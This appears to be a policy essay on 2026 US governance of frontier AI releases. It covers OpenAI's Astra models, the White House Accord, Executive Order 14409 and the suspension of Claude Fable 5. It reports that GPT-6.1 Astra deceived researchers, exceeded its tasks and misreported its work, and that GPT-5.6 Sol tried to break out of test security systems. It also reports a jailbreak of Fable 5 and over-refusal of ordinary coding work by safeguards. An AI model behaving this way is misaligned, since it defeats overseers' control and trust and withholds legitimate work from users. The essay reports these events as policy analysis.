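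OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged the safeguards good enough. In a test of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs to look for misuse and places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

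Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgement that those safeguards would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems, and each such refusal is a small wrongful hold. The results from GPT-6 Cyber give some idea of what defenders without access were missing. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated as high severity. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs, and Mozilla began releasing its own repairs. These are mostly counts of flaws found, so they don't show how much safer anyone's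 computer has become.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company refusing to release its own product. OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

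Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, partly because it respected such limits. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never tried. A good result for one version is evidently a poor guide to the next, so even a small update may need its own review.

The cancellation shows that executives will sometimes give up a launch while competing fiercely for customers. It does not prove that companies can be trusted with the decision, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and business customers would soon have complained. A model that customers loved and that harmed only other people would be a harder test. Mythos Preview came closer to that, and Anthropic held it back from most buyers for two months.

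### Why leave the decision with the company?

OpenAI's staff found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had heard of the model. An outside reviewer who saw it only in the last 30 days before release might have found them too, but would have known much less about how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI also paused the model's training without waiting for a hearing, a vote or a court ruling. A company with access to the model, the logs and the people who built it can act within hours.

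Companies can also vary access by user instead of only approving or refusing a release. OpenAI gave most users a restricted version of Astra, gave a few testers the advanced features and imposed tighter limits on suspicious accounts. A legislature could hardly make such distinctions by vote, and a regulator would need many technical staff to make them as quickly.

The obvious objection to letting the company decide is that it has money at stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI released the model too early. But executives who want to release a model for commercial reasons can also control the tests used to justify the release, which makes their judgement hard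 to trust even when it is right. The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest but objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold, designed the scale and did the assessment itself.

California has gone further in a lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the one about its culture.

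Even if OpenAI were better run, its models could harm people who never use them and have no say in their release. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for AI that improves itself without human involvement. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it wrote that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The same reasoning seems to apply, though more weakly, to a model that can already break into well-defended systems.

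### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

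Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. An independent committee of the board then reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

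This could correct a weakness, since directors who see an independent report are harder to mislead than directors who hear only from management. But none of the accord's four layers gives anyone outside the company a veto over a release. The company can still launch a model after an auditor reports that the controls are failing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Breaking a public promise could still be legally risky, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers and is already investigating several AI developers.

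Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but her concern is reasonable, because a company that hires and pays its own auditor can replace one that reports problems. Congress faced the same problem in accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but no such board exists for AI auditors.

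OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years, but its first agreements to embed them in the company show how much depends on the terms of access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the work also supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

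Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

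Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Both points can be true, but an assessor would look in employees' messages for signs that managers had rushed a safety review, which model tests alone would not reveal.

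The accord's signatories set their first deadlines more than two months after signing it. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra before any of these deadlines.

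## Executive Order 14409: review by the executive branch before release

The White House Accord left each company to decide when to release its own models. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 almost four months earlier, on 2 June 2026. The order lets federal agencies examine some models before release. Participation is formally voluntary, but within a month of the signing OpenAI had postponed a public launch at the government's request, and critics on the left and the right said the administration had created a de facto licensing system.

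### Bargaining over the number of days

The order followed months of debate inside the administration, where some officials feared that advanced models would dramatically speed up cyber attacks, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. The draft then gave the government up to 90 days with a model before public release, while companies had reportedly asked for 14. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow down their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

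Trump called off the signing at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed twelve days later allowed up to 30 days. That looks more like a compromise between 90 and 14 days than an estimate of how long it takes to test a model. The shorter limit did make the review easier to justify, since a 90-day wait would need three times the chance of averting a disaster that a 30-day wait would.

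Sources disagree about whether the draft would have made review compulsory. EDUCAUSE describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) includes an editor's note that the signed order was nearly identical to a draft Politico printed on 22 May, which also suggests that the draft scheme was voluntary, with a different number in it. But SiliconANGLE calls the signed order narrower than the draft, and earlier in May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the government did not need "coercive authority" over new models. Some sources may have had different drafts in mind, and others may have doubted that a company could safely decline a request from the president, whatever the draft called it.

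### What the order provides

The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a secret test of how good AI models are at hacking, along with a framework for examining the best of them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has only a consulting role, and the leaked draft did not include even that, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

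The NSA is a sensible choice for judging models' hacking ability because it employs hackers. But only cyber abilities count towards the threshold, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered while still building it. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The Federal Register text also requires the government to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

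Under the order, the government's 30 days of access come before the first partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If those partners then had the model to themselves for two months, the government's access could begin three months before the public's. The order doesn't set a length for the partners' early access. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government its model for only three days would still be taking part.

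Section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute and the courts would quickly block a permit system without statutory authority.

The order also does not specify what happens if the NSA finds a serious flaw on the 29th day or wants more time. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not use it to sue an agency that took 45 days. The company's only protection would be its freedom to release the model anyway.

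*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view. It argues that a workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous, and calls this a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 AI order. Congress could build on such a benchmark, but its members would first need permission to see it.

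### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most advanced model, and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. It had planned to open them to everyone that day. At the government's request, it instead gave access to roughly 20 customers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

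Accounts of the government's part differ. OpenAI announced only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But Sam Altman told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). In public, Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

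OpenAI did not think the model needed such treatment. It said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that its abilities stayed below the danger level OpenAI had set for itself. OpenAI did concede that Sol might prove dangerous in ways nobody had predicted, particularly when people used it together with other tools. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step towards a repeatable process, but warned that making it permanent would keep the model from developers, businesses and security professionals who could benefit from it.

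On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, and OpenAI released it the next day. The public had waited 13 days, within the 14 that companies had reportedly wanted. It is unclear how much of that wait was due to consultation. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before 26 June, so officials may have finished some of the testing by then and spent part of the 13 days agreeing among themselves.

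The hold also came at a different stage from the one the order covers. The order lets the government examine a model before any partner receives it. With GPT-5.6, the partners received the model on the first day and everyone else waited, and the order sets no limit for that stage. So even a company that had read the order closely could not have predicted what the government would ask for or how long it would take.

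### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

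On 4 August officials discussed the framework with more than ten AI companies in a closed meeting. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says participants were still considering whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been finished. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, with no single official in charge, which gives a company three offices to satisfy and no obvious person to ask for a decision.

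Administration advisers also told the companies that the government would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release. Officials may have reasoned that open models trail the best closed ones, so testing them could wait. That reasoning would no longer hold once an open model passed the NSA's threshold.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

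It is therefore hard to find out whether any later model went through the review. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 33 days after the framework was due, which left just enough time for a full 30-day review. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for hacking, so it would be surprising if the NSA did not consider the model covered. It is not public whether the agency examined Astra, for how long, or what it found. The same is true of GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra.

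### Is it licensing?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued when the order came out that it would really create compulsory approval. In late June he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that events had proved him right. (He added that the essay was not an official or unofficial view of OpenAI.)

His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. He argued that without a standard that would make them comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos, officials would answer "no" every time a developer asked to release one to the public. Officials are also more likely to be blamed for wrongly releasing a model than for wrongly holding one back, and without a standard they would have nothing to cite in their defence.

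Ball's prediction was too strong, since the government approved GPT-5.6 within two weeks without publishing a standard. But his underlying complaint still holds, because OpenAI could not know beforehand when the government would change its answer or what work on the model would lead it to do so. Even a good standard might not last, since Ball thought one written in June could be irrelevant by September.

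Ball also said that developers recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 took up about a ninth of it. OpenAI will have lost less than a ninth of its revenue from those months, since some customers had access during the wait and others could buy later. But a company that spends $100 billion on a data centre is counting on customers all over the world, and Ball feared a market panic if investors thought the government would let only about a hundred companies use the best models.

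Ball's most important argument is that officials who hold a model back until they know it is safe may prevent the developer from finding out whether it is. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with very strict safeguards, and Ball thought that large numbers of real users would have shown the company which safeguards it could safely relax. But a release to a few thousand customers could reveal most of the ways safeguards obstruct ordinary work, with less danger than a release to a few hundred million.

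Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion about licensing in August. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that several steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, which Conner reads as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

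Conner worries more than Ball about how a president could abuse the arrangement. Without public rules, the administration could decide before an election that the Republican National Committee was a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee was not. It could also block one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor. These cases are hypothetical, but secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect. Both writers still see a role for government. Ball calls the security concerns serious and legitimate, and Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, as long as companies can challenge it in court.

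The administration maintains the scheme is voluntary, and in June the White House described its dealings with developers as collaboration. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave the clearest statement of the administration's position in October, after Trump had chosen him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. He wanted the government to know about each step developers took while "not holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton said it was considering compulsory incident reports, which would come after a release.

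The review is voluntary under the law. Whether it is voluntary in practice depends on what would happen to a company that refused, and none seems to have tried. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, thinks that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The GPT-5.6 case supports her view, because OpenAI objected to the limit but obeyed it. That was de facto licensing for one model, during the two weeks when companies had just seen Anthropic punished. The evidence since August is too thin to tell whether it has become the normal way to release a frontier model.

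### Questions the framework should answer

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she asks whether the government is running a process with rules or merely reserving the right to intervene. The table compares her questions with the text of the order.

| Question | What the order provides | What De Mooy wants |
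|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified threshold for cyber abilities | A public account of the abilities that count and the evidence needed |
| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule for what follows | A fixed limit, then release unless the government invokes a legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Partners whom developers and the government choose together | Published criteria |
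| How can a developer object? | No procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to report | Yearly figures on reviews and prompt notice of restrictions |

De Mooy disputes officials' frequent claim that publishing a threshold would help enemies, pointing out that export controls have combined public thresholds with secret assessments for decades. A company selling encryption could look up the key length that triggered the rules without learning how the government would test its product. Some AI laws and bills base the threshold on the amount of computing used in training, such as 10²⁶ operations. Companies can calculate this before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger because better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold. De Mooy would use a public number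 only to decide which models to examine more closely.

Her second answer would change the scheme most. If a model can be released when the time runs out, the government has to find a reason and a legal power to hold it back, and the company can plan around the last possible date. She also proposes requiring officials to choose one of five outcomes in writing, which would show whether they had reached a conclusion or run out of time.

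Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has an institute for testing frontier models, with a much larger budget than its American counterpart. If the framework kept models from the British testers, the review could reduce what the world knows about those models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The federation wants the Pentagon to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the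 final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions those partners perform.

The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost but thinks this is manageable, because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. They could also work alongside the NSA instead of after it, so the extra assessment need not delay a release. But the contracts are also a weakness, because an assessor that depends on the Pentagon for work may be less willing to contradict the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, than to offend OpenAI.

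### Who does the testing

A review by people who cannot find a model's flaws delays release as much as a competent review but prevents no harm. The government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024, and in May 2026 other leading developers agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute. The centre was therefore about to receive more models while it was losing its leaders.

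In April the administration hired Collin Burns to run the centre, then removed him within days after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Ball wrote that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after the Mythos announcement and could not even talk to other agencies, and that he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of building frontier AI. Rejecting people who have worked for a leading developer guards against one kind of bias, but it also rules out most of the people who know how frontier models work.

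The centre is also short of money. It received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that AI testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to bring them into government for limited periods. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give the centre $20 million a year, but he thought it would eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

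Even the larger sum is small compared with the cost of delay. In the earlier invented example, each day a model waited cost the public $20 million, twice the centre's yearly budget. An extra $90 million a year would pay for itself if it shortened the reviews of all frontier models by a total of five days, even without counting the flaws that better testers would find.

The NSA may be in a stronger position than the civilian centre because it has long experience of hacking and can test models on classified systems. However, it doesn't publish how many people it has assigned to this work. The centre's weakness therefore matters most for dangers that the order leaves out, such as biological weapons or a model that deceives its developers.

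The centre's independence is also in doubt. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Supporters of the change hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that the AI industry dislikes, and nobody outside the government can check for this while the centre's reports stay unpublished.

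## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: an emergency order after release

The review under Executive Order 14409 happens before a model is released, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were already in use when the Commerce Department suspended them in June 2026. The government decided on the suspension within about a day, then spent 18 days working out with Anthropic what would be enough to end it.

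### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

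That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to give information about software flaws that it was supposed to withhold. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

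| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent; at least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, by the company's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access |
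| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, without reaching agreement |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | It lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Published counts of the suspension's length differ because they use different end dates. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but the public waited 19 days for Fable 5, until 1 July. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) calls it a 20-day showdown, which is right if both the first and last days are counted. Organisations approved on 26 June waited 14 days for Mythos 5.

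### A licence for any foreign person

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can privately notify a company through an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter of this kind, requiring a licence before it could provide either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, as well as organisations incorporated outside the US.

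The order covered foreigners in the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be treated as exporting it to their home country. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom needed the models for their work.

The rule concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. That seems to have been the government's intention. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised what the letter meant and called Lutnick back, Lutnick told him that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official quoted by Axios.

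The department could have written a narrower order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department's letter of 26 June exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar exemption on 12 June would have let Anthropic's staff keep working on the problem with access to the models, but it would not have helped the public. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* found no public evidence that Anthropic has since built a nationality check, so another order of this kind would probably have the same result.

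### Was it legal?

The letter relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted Canadians and Britons too. It also cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

A harder problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but never sees its weights or code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The rules also do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though an engineer could, with much work, recover some of the source code from it. This weakens a reply the government might make, that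 a rival can train its own model on Fable 5's answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls the government's probable reading a considerable stretch.

The bureau's later actions also cast doubt on its authority. In November it restricted remote use of advanced AI chips, although it had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

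Even if the order was legal, the procedure gave Anthropic little protection. The bureau did not have to warn the company or give detailed reasons. It could impose the restriction without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, but if Anthropic had applied for an ordinary licence to do what the order restricted, all three could have reviewed the application. Anthropic could have appealed within the bureau, but an appeal does not automatically suspend an order, and the official who hears appeals, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, works for Lutnick. The 2018 statute also rules out the usual lawsuit claiming that an agency acted unreasonably, though a company can still argue that an order went beyond the law.

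One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, made that argument in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once the models returned, so no judge decided whether the government may do this again.

### Who knew what before the order

Officials had about 24 hours between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it came from the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does testing for the Commerce Department. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but Axios did not report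 their length or results.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. A source at Anthropic said the company heard of no national security threat until it received the 90-minute deadline, and then got no details. Both sides describe calls that Friday in which Amodei argued that the problem was narrow, so they disagree mainly about whether those calls gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

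Anthropic's technical case was fairly strong. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It later tested older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had shown that report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents.

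But those tests show only that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing new, not what a determined attacker could have obtained from a model that Anthropic itself considered exceptionally good at hacking. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than a large one in a weaker model's. Anthropic could answer that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, which would unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and that several other defences remained in place.

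Officials may also have had reasons they did not give Anthropic. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, then learnt that the company had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Relations were already bad because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied that this played a part.

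If the list of partners was the real worry, recalling Fable 5 was an odd response, because better safeguards on the public model would not stop the wrong company from getting the restricted one.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked which tests supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction and who would decide. The government has not published its tests or the standard it used to lift the controls. Even the June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it.

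### What the 18 days cost

Anthropic wrote that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Far fewer people had probably used it, since it had been out for only three days. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* also reported that it was open only to business customers and paid subscribers. Anthropic has not published how many people lost access.

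Anthropic has not published its lost sales either. At launch, its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion in 18 days. The loss must have been a small part of that, because all its other models stayed available. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of the $2.3 billion and half of those sales went to other Claude models instead, both of which are guesses, Anthropic lost about $116 million.

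Later accounts do not establish how much the order hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic's prospectus for investors mentions it as an example of government action that could damage the company's reputation, but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for lost sales. Revenue grew 45 percent in the following quarter, to $16.8 billion. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls that slow for Anthropic but attributes it to stronger competition, unpopular models and Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data. FutureSearch used a forecasting model to estimate the effect on investors. When the government lifted the controls, the model's pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's market value rose from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. The suspension thus seems to have made a very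 bad outcome for the company more likely without changing the middle forecast much.

Defenders also lost time. If their head start over open-weight models is six months, the 14 days without Mythos 5 used up about 8 percent of it. Some partners waited longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June. But some may have kept using Mythos Preview, since the company had said its other models were unaffected. Security experts led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter, quoted by Steptoe, that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Nobody has counted the software flaws that went unrepaired because of the suspension.

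The suspension also damaged trust in American suppliers. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who feared that developers would become less open with the government. That would be harmful because officials depend on developers to tell them about dangerous abilities.

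### What the pause bought

The most direct gain was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time in stopping the method Amazon found, and it passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users soon after the relaunch that the model had become more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions.

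No public record shows how much of the 18 days went on fixing and retesting the safeguards, which was review time, and how much went on waiting for more agency heads to agree, which was consultation delay. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived in Washington wanting to show it had already solved the problem, but that the government's testers and the NSA found its changes inadequate and made it do more. The heads of several agencies then gave their approval one by one. Anthropic reports that the government's testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government recalled a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly, though they could still have wanted this flaw fixed.

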